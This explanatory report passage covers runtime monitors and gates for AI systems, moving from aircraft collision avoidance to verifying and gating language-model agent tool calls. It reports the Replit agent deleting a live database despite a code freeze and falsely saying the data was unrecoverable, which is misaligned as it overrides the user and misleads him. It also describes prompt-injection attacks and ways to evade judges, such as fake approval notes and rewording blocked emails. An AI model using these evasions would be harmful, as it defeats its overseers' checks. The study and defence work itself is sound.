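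In Simplex terms, the pilot is the primary controller and this roll and pull-up is the backup. *Automatic Collision Avoidance Technology / Fighter Risk Reduction Project* (Skoog, 2009), a set of NASA engineering slides, describes how the system decides when to take over. The system predicts the path the aircraft would follow if the recovery began now, including a short delay, the roll, a pull-up at five times the force of gravity, and the climb. It scans a digital terrain map and compares the predicted path with the highest ground at each distance. If the path would come too close to the ground, the autopilot starts the manoeuvre at once and returns control to the pilot when the aircraft is clear.

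The system tests the recovery path, not the aircraft's present course, so a pilot can dive straight at a mountain and keep control until the last moment when the recovery would still work.

This delay is deliberate. A wrapper can err by letting a forbidden action through (a miss) or by stopping a permitted one (a false block). Fighter pilots often have good reasons to fly low, and they can switch Auto GCAS off. One pilot told researchers that a single unnecessary pull-up would probably make pilots switch it off, so a false block could lead to misses later. The designers' priorities, in order, were to do no harm, not to interfere with the pilot's work, and to prevent collisions. Hobbs and colleagues write that this order was critical to the system's acceptance.

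In a 1995 study, engineers tried to decide what counts as interference by asking pilots to fly towards the ground and pull up when they no longer felt comfortable. The engineers measured how much longer each pilot could have waited before it was too late to avoid the ground. They concluded that an automatic recovery starting less than 1.5 seconds before that point was not a nuisance, because an alert pilot would already have acted. An aircraft flying at 400 knots covers about 300 metres in 1.5 seconds.

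Pilots can also choose a mode with smaller safety margins for low flying. The system doesn't activate during landing or refuelling, if the aircraft is too slow for the manoeuvre, or if equipment it relies on has failed. These exceptions prevent false blocks and dangerous manoeuvres, but they leave some situations without protection.

According to Skoog, an experimental F-16 made over 2,500 automatic recoveries during the 22 years of development before the system entered service, and the technology saved that aircraft from a crash in 1995.

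### Aircraft saved and missed

The Air Force began fitting Auto GCAS to its F-16s in September 2014. The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* credits it with saving 11 aircraft and 12 pilots since then, while Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS* counts 12 saves and 13 pilots. EurAsian Times' *F-22 ‘Disaster Averted’* counts 12 F-16s and three F-22s. The totals probably differ because they were compiled at different times and include different aircraft. Popular Science reported that two of the pilots saved had lost consciousness over Nevada in separate incidents in 2020.

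The record of failures is much less clear, because these counts include only saves. Two F-16 pilots died in crashes of this kind in November and December 2014, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine, but the Air Force had only just started installing the system, so the deaths don't show that it failed. The Air Force Research Laboratory says that Auto GCAS can prevent 98% of these fatal F-16 accidents, but confirming that figure would require a count of failures as well as saves.

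*Analysis of the Ground Collision Avoidance System* tested NASA's version of the software for light aircraft in over 60,000 simulated conditions and found that it protected the aircraft in 98.5% of them. But on records of more than 8,000 real flights, it would have intervened unnecessarily in over 30%, especially around airports, so few pilots would leave it switched on.

Avoiding the ground is harder for light aircraft in one respect, because their autopilots normally pull up much more gently than a fighter's and so have to start earlier. In *14 CFR Part 23 Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System Certification Roadmap*, LeClair, Stone and Winiecki (2024) report that choosing among several escape routes can partly make up for this. Their experimental system caused few unnecessary interventions in 53 test flights, though that is a small sample.

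### When other drivers are part of the problem

Mountains stay where they are, but the car in front may brake at any moment. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017), in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, deal with this through a set of rules called Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS). The three worked at Mobileye, a company that makes driver-assistance technology. One rule sets the minimum gap behind another car travelling in the same direction:

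gap = vρ + ½aρ² + (v + aρ)²/(2b) − w²/(2B).

Here v is the speed of the rear car, ρ is its response time, a is the most it might accelerate before responding, and b is how hard it will then brake. The front car is travelling at speed w and can brake no harder than B. If the formula gives a negative number, the minimum gap is zero.

Suppose both cars are travelling at 20 metres per second. The rear car takes one second to respond, might accelerate at 2 metres per second squared in that time and then brakes at 5. If the front car can brake at up to 8, the minimum gap is 20 + 1 + 48.4 − 25 = 44.4 metres.

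The proof that this gap is enough depends on B. If the front car hits a parked lorry and stops instantly, the last term disappears and the rear car needs 69.4 metres. With a gap of 44.4 metres, it could hit the wreck at about 16 metres per second, even though its driver followed the rule. RSS could require the longer gap everywhere, but in heavy traffic other drivers would keep moving into it.

*Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) used a theorem prover to verify that Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS) prevents collisions between cars in the same lane, under the model's assumptions. In *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety*, Hasuo (2022) explains that the rules break safety down into conditions people can check, and that each guarantee rests on stated assumptions.

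But some of those assumptions concern people. According to *Algorithmic Ethics* (2021), RSS would lead to zero accidents if every car followed it, and its line between assertive and aggressive driving depends on what a society accepts. The value of B also depends on a judgment. Engineers can measure how hard cars brake, but somebody has to decide how unlikely an emergency must be before the rule may ignore it. Auto GCAS doesn't require assumptions about how others should behave, because it only avoids terrain.

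### What a software agent lacks

These methods work because the designers can describe the danger with a few variables and predict it with well-known physics. For the car, the only variables are its speed, its distance from the wall and the strength of its brakes. An F-16 is far more complicated, but Auto GCAS has to predict only one short manoeuvre over terrain that is already in its map.

There is also a safe fallback, as long as the monitor acts in time. A car can stop, an aircraft can pull up or circle, and a spacecraft can move to a safe orbit.

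The situation of a language-model agent that manages a company's files and email can't be described by a few variables and known physics. It includes the contents of every file and what the recipients of the agent's messages already know, and no equation predicts what a customer will do after reading an email. A monitor can read a message before it is sent, but it can't simulate the consequences to confirm that the agent could still return to a safe state.

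The agent has a limited fallback, since it can usually stop work without anything crashing. But stopping doesn't recall an email it has already sent, and an agent that stops halfway through a job can leave things worse than before, as with the transfer of hospital records. A deleted file can be restored only if somebody kept a copy.

Keeping the monitor separate is also harder with an AI agent. Auto GCAS lets the pilot switch it off, which is reasonable because the pilot wants to survive the flight. An untrusted agent shouldn't be able to switch off its monitor, but an agent with broad access to a computer may be able to tamper with a monitor running on it. That would violate Sha's condition that the complex software cannot corrupt the simple software.

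Designers can recover some of these advantages by giving the agent a narrower task. If it can only move money between two accounts that the same company owns, the state is two balances, the effect of each transfer is known, and another transfer can reverse any mistake.

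## What can be verified about an agent whose workings are hidden

An agent that can only move money between two accounts is easy to check, but people also want agents that do much more. People can try to prove before such an agent runs that it will never do harm, but no general method exists for doing this. Checking each action as the agent proposes it is more practical, although a checker can enforce only certain rules and makes mistakes when a rule needs judgement.

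### Why no program can detect every harmful program

The difficulty goes back to the halting problem, which is to determine whether a given program will eventually stop or run forever. Alan Turing and Alonzo Church independently showed that this problem is undecidable, meaning that no program can solve it correctly in every case. If one could, somebody could write a second program that uses it to predict whether the second program will stop and then does the opposite, making the prediction wrong.

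Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2016), in *Superintelligence cannot be contained*, which became a journal article in 2021, prove that detecting harm is undecidable too:

1. Take any program T. It runs in isolation, so running it harms nobody.
2. Write a new program that runs T and, if T stops, does something harmful.
3. The new program harms people if and only if T stops.
4. A perfect harm detector could therefore solve the halting problem, which is impossible.

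For example, T could search for an even number above 2 that is not the sum of two primes, and stop if it finds one. Determining whether the new program is harmful would then require settling Goldbach's conjecture, which has been unsolved since 1742. Watching the program run would not help much, because mathematicians have checked every even number up to 4 × 10¹⁸ without finding a counterexample.

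Rice's theorem generalises the result to every property of what a program computes that some programs have and others lack. No algorithm can decide for every program whether it has such a property. "Never harms anyone" and "is aligned" are both properties of this kind, but a program's length is not, since it concerns the program's text. Rice's theorem therefore rules out a "universal alignment verifier", which *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (2026) defines as an algorithm that decides, for any program, whether its behaviour is aligned.

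*On Controllability of AI* (2020) objects that Alfonseca and colleagues' proof works only for arbitrary programs. A program that sets signals from a fixed table of twenty entries is easy to check, even though Rice's theorem rules out a general method for checking what all programs do. Alfonseca and colleagues reply, in effect, that a superintelligent machine would have to be able to run any program on any input, so nobody could treat it as a special case.

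A verifier can also avoid the contradiction by sometimes giving no verdict. It might certify only programs that it can prove safe and reject the rest, including some that are harmless. *Incompleteness of AI Safety Verification via Kolmogorov Complexity* (2026) shows that any fixed verifier that never certifies a violation must reject some behaviour that complies. Beyond a certain level of Kolmogorov complexity (the length of the shortest program that produces a given description), it cannot certify compliant behaviour, however much computing power it has. The title of *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program* (2026) states a similar limit. These limits prevent such a verifier from approving every safe agent, but it may still be enough for somebody who needs only one safe and useful agent.

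### The cost of checking a finite agent

Rice's theorem does not strictly apply to present language models. *No Certificate for Alignment* (Agarwal, 2026) points out that a model with a fixed limit on input length and finite numerical precision cannot carry out every possible computation. In principle, someone could check such a model by trying every input. But if it reads text in units drawn from a vocabulary of 100,000, there are 10⁵⁰⁰⁰ possible inputs of 1,000 units, so checking it is practical only if there is a shortcut.

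There is probably no fast method for checking the properties of every neural network, where "fast" means that the running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the network's size. Agarwal relies on an earlier proof that checking even simple properties of a common type of network is NP-hard. A method that was fast for every network would therefore also give fast methods for a huge range of other problems, including many in scheduling and logic. Most computer scientists doubt that such methods exist, though nobody has proved that they don't.

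Agarwal concludes that no verifier can be sound (it never certifies a misaligned system), complete (it certifies every aligned one) and fast. Existing methods each give up one of these:

| Method | Sound? | Complete? | Fast? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact solvers | Yes | Yes, for simple properties and a limited range of inputs | No |
| Bounds on the network's output | Yes | No | Yes |
| Scores on tests | No | Only in the sense that every system above the pass mark passes | Yes |

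The second method calculates a range for each part of the network in turn. Suppose a network copies its input x into two units and outputs 0.6 plus the first unit minus the second. The output is always 0.6, so it meets a requirement to stay at or above 0.5. But if x can be anything from 0.5 to 1, the method keeps only the range of each unit and loses the fact that the two are equal. Its lower bound on the output therefore uses 0.5 for the first unit and 1 for the second, which gives 0.1, too low to verify the requirement. If x is between 0.5 and 0.6, the lower bound rises to 0.5 and the network passes.

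Splitting the input's range into five narrow ranges would certify this network completely. The same approach needs 25 combinations for two inputs and about 10⁷⁰ for 100 inputs.

Agarwal tested the method on a real network with two inputs and only 129 parameters, trained to keep its output at or above 0.5 throughout a square region. The method certified areas up to 49% of the square but was inconclusive for areas of 64% or more. For the whole square, it could guarantee only that the output was at least 0.0002. The network may still have met the 0.5 threshold there, since the method's lower bound may have been too loose.

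Agarwal also argues that a fast verifier would fail even if fast methods for NP-hard problems existed, because it can examine only finitely many inputs. In the example, a system responds to any number above a hidden threshold and counts as aligned if the threshold is at most 0.05. A tester who tries 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 0.9 gets the same answers from a system with a threshold of 0.04 as from one with 0.06, so the tester can't accept the aligned system without also accepting the misaligned one.

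The second argument fails if the tester knows that the limit is 0.05, because trying 0.05 separates the two systems at once. Agarwal's formal bound avoids this problem by placing the limit in the widest gap the tester has left untested. This is a fair model of a complicated agent, since nobody knows which input will set off the bad behaviour. But the argument also assumes that the verifier learns only from trying inputs. A verifier that can read the network can draw conclusions about infinitely many inputs at once, as the method of bounds does. The argument therefore applies only to an agent whose workings are hidden, and Brown and colleagues had already shown that no finite number of observations can certify exact alignment for such an agent.

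### How strict the safety requirement has to be

*The Alignment Trap* (Yao, 2025) gives a similar result for safety instead of alignment. An agent can be built to read the values of a logical formula's true-or-false variables, act safely if they make the formula true, and act unsafely otherwise. This agent is perfectly safe exactly when the formula is true for every combination of values. Checking that is coNP-complete, which makes it about as hard as the NP-hard problems. A single unsafe input quickly proves that an agent is unsafe, but nobody knows of an equally short proof that works for every safe agent.

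If the formula fails for even one combination, the agent's error rate is at least 1 in 2ᵐ. The proof therefore covers only requirements stricter than that, which amount to demanding no errors at all. It doesn't support Yao's claim that it is this hard to check whether an agent makes fewer than one error in a million. One in a million is below 1 in 2ᵐ only if m is at most 19, and 19 true-or-false inputs have only 524,288 combinations, which a computer can try one by one.

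Random testing can check a looser requirement, such as a low error rate, however many possible inputs there are. If an agent passes about three million random tests without an error, people can be 95% confident that it errs less than once in a million tries. This assumes that the tests resemble the agent's real work and that the agent doesn't behave differently when tested. The tests don't prove the error rate, and a low rate doesn't stop an attacker from searching for an input that causes an error.

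### Agents designed for verification

All of these hardness results concern the worst case. Großmann agrees that they do not imply that every restricted system is hard to verify, but argues that the worst case is the right one to study for general guarantees.

Supporters of formal verification, which uses mathematical proof to check software, answer that nobody needs to verify arbitrary programs, because engineers can design a system together with a proof that it is safe. An untrusted AI system could write both, since checking a proof is much easier than finding one. Alfonseca and colleagues accept that formal verification has worked in areas such as train scheduling, where the programs and their inputs are tightly restricted. But they think it would be useless for a superintelligence, which would take the state of the world as its input and work on problems like epidemics and poverty.

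Some properties of an agent are much easier to verify than others. A programmer can prove that a machine's controller never runs two motors in opposite directions, since that is a fact about the controller. It is far harder to prove that a program's ordinary-looking requests will never set off an unknown fault in somebody else's database, because even a program designed for verification doesn't contain a description of everyone else's software.

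People can sometimes prevent harm without predicting what an agent will do. The program in Alfonseca and colleagues' proof runs T first and does its harm afterwards. A wrapper that recognises the harmful action can block it when the program attempts it, without determining whether T stops. Großmann cites the proof as a limit on monitoring at runtime, but it limits such monitoring only when the consequences of an action are themselves unpredictable. If the agent asks to start an unknown program on another computer, for example, the wrapper again has to predict what a program will do.

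### What a gate can enforce

A language-model agent acts through tool calls, which are requests for other software to do something, such as send an email. A gate is a wrapper that allows, blocks or rewrites these calls before they take effect.

The theory of gates is older than language models. In *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000), Schneider worked out which rules a program can enforce by monitoring another program as it runs. The enforceable rules are safety properties, meaning rules whose every violation shows up after finitely many steps. *Science of Security Historical Perspective*, a set of slides, gives the theorem's assumptions. The monitor sees every relevant event and can block it, and nobody can tamper with the monitor. It judges only the current run, and rejects an action only on the basis of what has happened so far. A monitor restricted in this way cannot exactly enforce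 a limit on crash risk, such as the one for Heck and colleagues' drone in the eastern valley.

Hamlen, Morrisett and Schneider later corrected and refined the result in *Computability Classes for Enforcement Mechanisms*. To enforce a safety property exactly, a monitor must be able to work out whether the next action would violate it. "Never start a program that will run forever" is a safety property, since the violation happens when the program starts, but no monitor can enforce it exactly because that would mean solving the halting problem.

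*What Can Be Enforced?* (Ray, 2026) establishes exactly which rules a gate can enforce on actions that nobody can undo. The gate must block every violation, whatever the agent proposes, and never interfere with an agent that follows the rule. It may remember a fixed amount of information, such as whether the user has logged in, and may keep counters, such as the amount paid to each recipient. Ray proves that such a gate exists if and only if the rule is a safety property and a program with this kind of memory can recognise when a sequence of actions is still acceptable. The gate runs that program and blocks any action that would make the sequence unacceptable.

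Ray's main example is an assistant that sends emails and makes payments. One rule caps the total it may pay any one recipient in a day. Suppose the cap is £500 and the assistant has already paid a plumber £300 that day. The gate blocks a further payment of £250, because the total would be £550. The blocked payment doesn't count towards the total, so the gate will still allow one of £200. The date has to come from a clock that the assistant can't change, or the assistant could reset the total by changing the date. Another rule bars the assistant from sending anything more once the user has revoked its access. To enforce this rule, the gate only has to record whether the user has revoked access.

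No gate can enforce the rule "every payment is eventually confirmed", because it must allow or block each payment before it is known whether a confirmation will follow. Blocking the payment interferes with an assistant that would have obtained the confirmation, but if the gate allows it and no confirmation ever comes, the rule is broken and the money has already been spent. Like "the parcel eventually arrives", the rule is not a safety property.

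Ray's general proof uses the same idea. If a rule is not a safety property, there is some forbidden sequence of actions during which the agent could still comply with the rule after every step. A gate that never interferes with good behaviour must allow each step, and so allows the whole sequence.

Letting the gate rewrite actions doesn't help. A monitor that could hold the payment until the confirmation arrived could enforce the rule, but only where payments can wait. Otherwise, the designers have to settle for a different rule, such as "make no new payment while an earlier one is unconfirmed". A gate can enforce this second rule, which limits the damage to one unconfirmed payment.

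Ray's theorem assumes that a blocked action has no effect. This is reasonable when the action is a payment, but less reasonable when the block stops an agent halfway through a job.

### Checking the rulebook itself

A company with hundreds of rules would also want to check that they make sense, for example by finding rules that can never block anything, which are probably mistakes. Ray shows that whether software can find such rules depends on the language the company writes them in.

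Whether a rule will ever block something is undecidable if the rules can use two counters that go up and down, and can test whether each is zero. Two such counters are enough to simulate any computer program, so a tool that could always answer this question would solve the halting problem.

The problem becomes decidable if the counters only go up and the rules compare them only with fixed numbers. Once the payments to a recipient would pass £500, the size of the excess doesn't affect the analysis, so there are only finitely many cases. Since each recipient has a separate cap, the software needs to track only one recipient to find out whether the rule can ever block a payment. Ray proves that the memory this analysis needs grows no faster than a fixed power of the rulebook's size, although the analysis may still take a long time.

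This restricted language covers daily caps, revoked access and rules such as "log in before opening a file", but not comparisons between counters, such as "total payments may not exceed total refunds by more than £500". The difference between two rising counters can fall, so allowing such rules could make the problem undecidable again.

### Rules that need judgement

Another rule forbids the assistant to email personal data to anyone who isn't on an approved list. The gate can check the recipient against the list, but no simple test shows whether a message contains personal data. For example, "the man in the corner house with the limp" might identify someone without naming him. Designers therefore use a judge, usually another language model, to score how likely each message is to break the rule.

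Suppose that the scores of emails to unapproved recipients turn out like this:

| Judge's score | Share of forbidden emails | Share of harmless emails |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 5% | 80% |
| Medium | 25% | 18% |
| High | 70% | 2% |

If the gate blocks only emails with high scores, it misses 30% of forbidden emails and blocks 2% of harmless ones. If it also blocks emails with medium scores, it misses only 5% of forbidden emails but blocks 20% of harmless ones. If it blocks a random half of the medium-scoring emails, the rates fall halfway between the two, at 17.5% missed and 11% falsely blocked.

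Compared with any of these options, a gate using the same scores can lower one error rate only by raising the other. By the Neyman–Pearson lemma, the best gate first blocks the scores that are most common among forbidden emails relative to harmless ones. Here, a high score is 35 times as common among forbidden emails as among harmless ones, a medium score is 1.4 times as common, and a low score is much less common. Changing the threshold trades one error for the other, so reducing both requires a judge that uses more information or makes better use of what it has.

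For example, it may matter who asked for an action. Ray compared 123 pairs of identical actions. In each pair, one instruction came from the user and the other from text that a tool had returned, which an attacker might have written. A judge that ignored the source would give the unauthorised action the higher score half the time, and so did the smallest of three models, with half a billion parameters. The model with 3 billion parameters gave it the higher score in 56% of pairs, and the one with 7 billion did so in 97%.

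### Small error rates over long tasks

An error rate that is small for one action can be large over a whole task. Suppose a better judge misses 5% of forbidden proposals and blocks 2% of harmless ones, and that its errors are independent.

- If the agent makes 20 forbidden proposals, the chance that the gate lets at least one through is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%.
- If a harmless task takes 100 steps, the chance that the gate interrupts it at least once is 1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰, or 87%.

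The judge could miss no more than about one forbidden proposal in 400 if the first figure is to fall to 5%, and could wrongly block no more than about one harmless step in 1,000 if the second is to fall to 10%. Meeting both limits is hard because of the tradeoff between these two kinds of error.

The risk is much lower if the agent rarely proposes anything forbidden. If each proposal has an independent 1% chance of being forbidden, a gate that misses 5% of forbidden proposals lets at least one through in about 5% of 100-step tasks.

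Independence is also a strong assumption. If the agent proposes the same email 20 times and the judge always gives it the same score, the chance of a miss stays at 5%. If the agent rewords the email after every block, the chance is closer to the 64% for 20 independent attempts, and it could be higher if the agent learns from the blocks which wording gets through.

### What calibration guarantees

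So far we have assumed that the designers know how often the judge is wrong. In practice they have to estimate it from examples, and conformal calibration is a way to choose a threshold with a guarantee that holds even for a small sample. The designers collect n forbidden proposals, have the judge score them, and pick the most lenient threshold for which

(number of examples missed + 1) / (n + 1) ≤ the permitted miss rate.

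With 19 examples of forbidden proposals and a permitted miss rate of 5%, the gate must block all 19, so the threshold is the lowest of their scores. The guarantee holds because a new forbidden proposal of the same kind is equally likely to rank anywhere among the 20, so the chance that it scores below all the others is at most 1 in 20. This is true even if the judge is poor, but a poor judge gives some forbidden proposals very low scores, and the gate then has to block nearly everything.

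With fewer than 19 hostile examples, no threshold can guarantee a miss rate of 5% or less, so the method blocks every action. This happened in Ray's experiment, where 23 judges scored 97 harmless instructions and 35 hostile ones. Ray calibrated on half of the data at a time, which left only 17 or 18 hostile examples, so at the 5% limit every judge had to block everything, however good it was. At a 10% limit, Gemma-2-9B, a small model from Google, missed 1% of the hostile instructions but blocked 78% of the harmless ones.

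Long tasks need many more examples. To keep the risk over 20 steps below 5%, the simplest approach is to allow a miss rate of 0.25% per step, which takes at least 399 examples. Ray shows that designers can avoid needing the extra examples by calibrating on whole tasks, in which case 19 may be enough. But each example then has to be a complete record of a task like the ones the agent will face, and these records are harder to collect.

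The guarantee holds on average over all the samples the designers might have drawn, so an unlucky sample can produce a threshold that misses more than the permitted share. It also assumes that future violations resemble the examples, but an attacker can make them differ. Ray added a short note to each hostile instruction saying that an administrator had already approved it. With the threshold fixed at 0.5, this clearly raised the miss rate for 8 of 11 judges, by 20 to 60 percentage points.

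If designers know the largest increase that an attacker can cause, they can allow for it. Ray proves that the risk over a task is at most the calibrated risk plus that increase multiplied by the number of steps. With a calibrated risk of 5%, 20 steps and an increase of 2 percentage points, the limit is 45%. With an increase of 20 points, the limit is over 100% and guarantees nothing. Ray's experiment shows that increases of that size happen, but it can't show how large they could get with a better attack.

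### How blocking changes later proposals

Even without an attacker, the examples may stop being representative once the gate is switched on, because the agent can react to being blocked. Two assistants might behave identically when nothing blocks them, but after a blocked email, one gives up and the other tries to send the same data in different words. Both have the same records from before the gate existed and the same scores from the judge, yet the second needs a gate that keeps intervening. Ray proves that no analysis of such records and scores can, in general, determine how good a trade-off between safety and interruptions is possible once the gate is on.

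Ray also ran an agent 949 times without a gate and 949 times with each of two gates. Some of the material the agent read contained hostile instructions.

| | Successful attacks | Calls the gate stopped | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| No gate | 45 | – | 25.4% |
| Lenient gate | 30 | 12% | 24.3% |
| Strict gate | 4 | 78% | 18.0% |

The strict gate prevented most attacks by stopping most of what the agent tried to do. The lenient gate's improvement could have been due to chance.

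In a separate comparison on 389 matched runs, 34 attacks succeeded only without the strict gate, and 5 succeeded only with it. For the lenient gate, 29 succeeded only without it and 22 only with it. Ray takes the attacks that succeeded only with a gate as proof that blocking one action can lead the agent to take another harmful one. Ordinary variation between runs might explain some of these attacks. Either way, counting the attacks that a gate blocks would overstate how many it prevents.

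If designers know how the agent responds to a block, they can calculate the best possible gate. Ray did this for an invented two-step task in which the agent may try again. With the risk limited to 5%, the average intervention cost was 0.55 for a gate that remembered everything so far, 0.86 for one that used only the current score and the step number, and 1.14 for one with a fixed threshold. The calculation requires the probability of every response the agent might make, which is easy to supply for an invented agent. For a real one, designers would have to estimate those probabilities by running the agent with the gate on.

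## Checking the tool calls of language-model agents

Suppose a programmer asks a coding agent to clear out an old test database, and the agent picks the live one, called "customers", by mistake. The language model can't delete anything itself. It writes a tool call with the name of a tool ("delete database") and its arguments ("customers"), and an ordinary program carries the call out. A gate works between these two steps:

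1. The model writes the call.
2. The program holds the call back and passes it to the gate, usually with a record of what has happened so far.
3. The gate compares the call with its rules.
4. It allows the call, blocks it, rewrites it (by making a backup instead, for example) or asks a person.
5. The model receives either the tool's output or a message explaining the block, and writes its next call.

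Many agents have run without such a gate. In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, the founder of the software community SaaStr, reported that a coding agent from the company Replit had deleted his live database during a code freeze, after he had told it to change nothing. His instruction was only text in the model's input, and no separate program enforced it. The agent also told him that he could not restore the data, but he did. Replit's chief executive then announced that the company would separate development databases from live ones.

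### Rules written by hand

*AgentSpec* (Wang, Poskitt and Sun, 2025) provides a small language for writing a gate's rules. Each rule names an event that triggers it, the conditions to check, and a response. A rule to protect the live database would be triggered by any deletion, check whether the database is on a list of test databases, and ask the user if it isn't. A rule can also stop the task, carry out a different action that the designers have chosen, or make the model reconsider its plan, which is the only one of these responses that relies on the model's judgement.

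Each condition is an ordinary Python function, so the same call in the same situation always gets the same verdict. Loading a rule and checking its conditions takes a few milliseconds, while a typical coding task takes about 25 seconds.

Wang and colleagues gave a coding agent 750 risky instructions, 30 in each of 25 categories. The agent tried to run code in 422 cases, and the rules flagged 333 of them. In two categories the rules flagged nothing, because the agent's code didn't contain the flaw it had been told to write. In the other categories they flagged 91% of the programs. However, the researchers had written the rules from descriptions of these same risks. They also inspected the flagged programs and judged about one in six to be harmless.

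A second test used a household robot. Without rules, it carried out up to 79% of the dangerous instructions in a category, such as pouring water onto a laptop. With 12 rules, it carried out none, but its success rate on safe tasks fell from 58.6% to 54.3%. One rule, which allowed pouring only into or onto objects on a list, prevented 96 of the 250 dangerous cases.

Someone has to write all these rules. When OpenAI's o1 model did so, its rules caught 87% of the risky code. Some were too narrow and protected only the configuration files named in its examples. Another rule was too broad and banned all pouring, which prevented the robot from watering a houseplant.

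### Rules taken from policy documents

Companies often already have rules, in handbooks that run to hundreds of pages. *ShieldAgent* (Chen, Kang and Li, 2025) uses a language model to extract them and turn each one into a formula in temporal logic, built from yes-or-no statements such as "the user has confirmed the deletion". The model then splits up vague rules, merges duplicates and groups the rules by action, so that ShieldAgent checks a deletion only against the rules about deletions.

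While the protected agent works, a second agent judges whether each statement is true by searching the record or calling other tools. A program then checks the formulas. The verdict is less predictable than AgentSpec's, because a language model may be wrong about whether the user confirmed.

Since some extracted rules will be faulty, breaking one doesn't automatically lead to a block. Each rule has a weight, learned from examples of safe and unsafe actions, and a situation becomes more probable as the total weight of the rules it satisfies grows. ShieldAgent allows an action if

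P(action) − P(no action) ≥ ε,

where ε is a threshold that users can adjust. Suppose a deletion breaks one rule of weight θ, while doing nothing breaks none. If these are the only two possibilities, the difference is −(1 − e^(−θ))/(1 + e^(−θ)). That comes to −0.10 for a weight of 0.2 and −0.91 for a weight of 3. With ε = −0.2, the deletion goes ahead in the first case but not in the second. A badly extracted rule therefore does less damage, but the agent can break a sound rule whose weight is too low.

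Chen and colleagues tested ShieldAgent on recorded runs of web agents, some of which attackers had manipulated. ShieldAgent judged 90.4% of runs correctly when the attack had corrupted the agent's memory and 91.7% when it had altered the web page. It wrongly flagged 5.6% and 4.0% of safe runs, respectively. GPT-4o, when asked about every rule in turn, was right about 82% of the time and wrongly flagged 15% to 18% of safe runs. It also took more than twice as long as ShieldAgent, which needed over 30 seconds per run.

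The guard's results were more modest when it supervised a working web agent. On GitLab, a site for managing software projects, the share of completed tasks that complied with the policies rose from 22.8% to 50.7%, so almost half still broke a rule. These percentages cover only completed tasks and don't measure how many tasks the guard kept the agent from completing.

### Manuals that also say what to do next

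An agent that runs into a block may simply try the same call again. Anand, Chatzi and colleagues (2026), in *MENTOR*, address this by turning a workflow manual into a gate that also suggests the next step. Their example is a manual for business travel with three rules:

- Check the distance before making any booking.
- Do not fly if the distance is under 500 kilometres.
- Book business class only if the trip is urgent and no economy seat is available.

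The first two rules concern the order of events, so they become formulas in temporal logic. MENTOR applies them to each route separately, because checking the distance from Toronto to Chicago shouldn't permit a booking to Montreal. The third rule concerns the arguments of a call, so it becomes a constraint for an SMT solver, a program that checks whether a set of logical and arithmetic conditions can all hold at once and, if so, finds values that satisfy them.

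MENTOR treats the temporal formulas as a game against the environment, much as a classical shield does. At each point, the solution marks which calls are unsafe and which make progress. Suppose the agent's first call is to book a train to Chicago. MENTOR blocks it, quotes the rule and suggests checking the distance, which turns out to be 700 kilometres. If the agent then tries to book a business-class flight for a trip that isn't urgent, the solver suggests economy instead.

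MENTOR also blocks the agent from declaring the task finished until it has a confirmed booking. This comes close to enforcing "the trip is eventually booked", but no gate can guarantee that, because the agent may keep making useless calls. After a preset number of calls, MENTOR lets the agent stop even without a booking.

The advice can reach the agent in two ways. A prompt shield adds text to the tool's output, which works with any agent. A token shield changes the model's probabilities for its next token, or piece of text. It sets the probability to zero for tokens that could only lead to an unsafe tool and raises it for tokens that continue a useful call. This requires access to the probabilities, so a token shield doesn't suit an agent whose internals are inaccessible.

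Anand and colleagues measured the share of tasks on which an agent succeeded in all five attempts. With the prompt shield, GPT-5.4 mini improved from 34% to 61% on airline tasks and from 21% to 40% on retail tasks. Claude Haiku 4.5 improved from 55% to 64% on airline tasks, but its change on retail tasks, from 23% to 26%, was within the margin of error. Weak models improved the most. Without a shield, Llama 3.1 did not succeed in all five attempts at any banking task, but it did so on 76% of them with the prompt shield and 43% with the token shield.

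AgentSpec and other guards helped less in the same tests, often because agents kept repeating blocked calls. These results are good evidence for giving agents advice, but weaker evidence against hand-written rules, since Anand and colleagues generated AgentSpec's rules with their own translation software.

The translation is the least certain part of MENTOR. One language model writes the formulas, another writes test cases from the manual, and a third settles disagreements. If two models misread an ambiguous sentence in the same way, they will agree and the error will go unnoticed. A fourth model must translate free text while the agent works, for example to decide whether a tool has reported a distance under 500 kilometres.

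### Granting access in advance

All three designs check for calls that break a rule. The principle of least privilege, which is much older than language models, is instead to give a program only the access its task requires. An agent told to clear out a test database could receive permission to delete only databases whose names begin with "test". A call to delete "customers" would then fail even if nobody had thought to protect that database.

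*Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) applies the principle to tool calls. A policy lists the calls that the agent may make, with limits on their arguments, and the gate blocks all others. Writing a new policy by hand for every task would be tedious, so a language model drafts one from the user's request and proposes changes as the agent gathers more information.

These changes are a weak point, because the text an agent reads may contain hostile instructions. For example, a user asks an agent to carry out the tasks in an email from Alice. Alice asks for a summary of recent messages on Slack, a workplace chat service, so the agent needs permission to read messages and post there. But one of the messages contains an instruction to forward the whole inbox to a stranger. Alice's request and the hostile instruction both require more access, and both come from text the agent has read.

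Progent uses an SMT solver to compare the old policy P with the proposed policy P′. If A(P) is the set of calls that P allows, the change takes effect automatically only if

A(P′) ⊆ A(P).

A change that limits Slack posts to a single recipient passes this test, but one that adds permission to send email fails and needs separate approval, even if the hostile message has fully manipulated the model that drafted the change. In the experiments, only 6% of changes needed approval.

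On AgentDojo, a benchmark in which agents do office, banking and travel tasks while reading hostile instructions, Progent cut the share of attacks that succeeded from 39.9% to 1.0%. The agents completed about as many legitimate tasks as before. In this test, Shi and colleagues imitated a careless user with an approver that accepted every request. When a person reviewed each request instead, no attacks succeeded.

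Least privilege can't prevent harm that an agent does with access it needs. If its task is to choose a hotel, a hostile listing may lead it to pick a bad one. If its task is to delete old customer records, it needs permission to delete customer records, and the policy may not be able to limit that permission to the old ones.

### Why general rules stop harmless work

A few rules that suited every agent, such as "get approval before deleting anything", would save effort. *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (Kekatos, Lekidis and colleagues, 2026) tested five such rules, which require approval before an agent destroys data, turns off protections, moves money, sends information out or changes a device's settings. The researchers wrote the rules in a temporal logic and used an existing monitoring program to check recorded tool calls against them, without running any agent.

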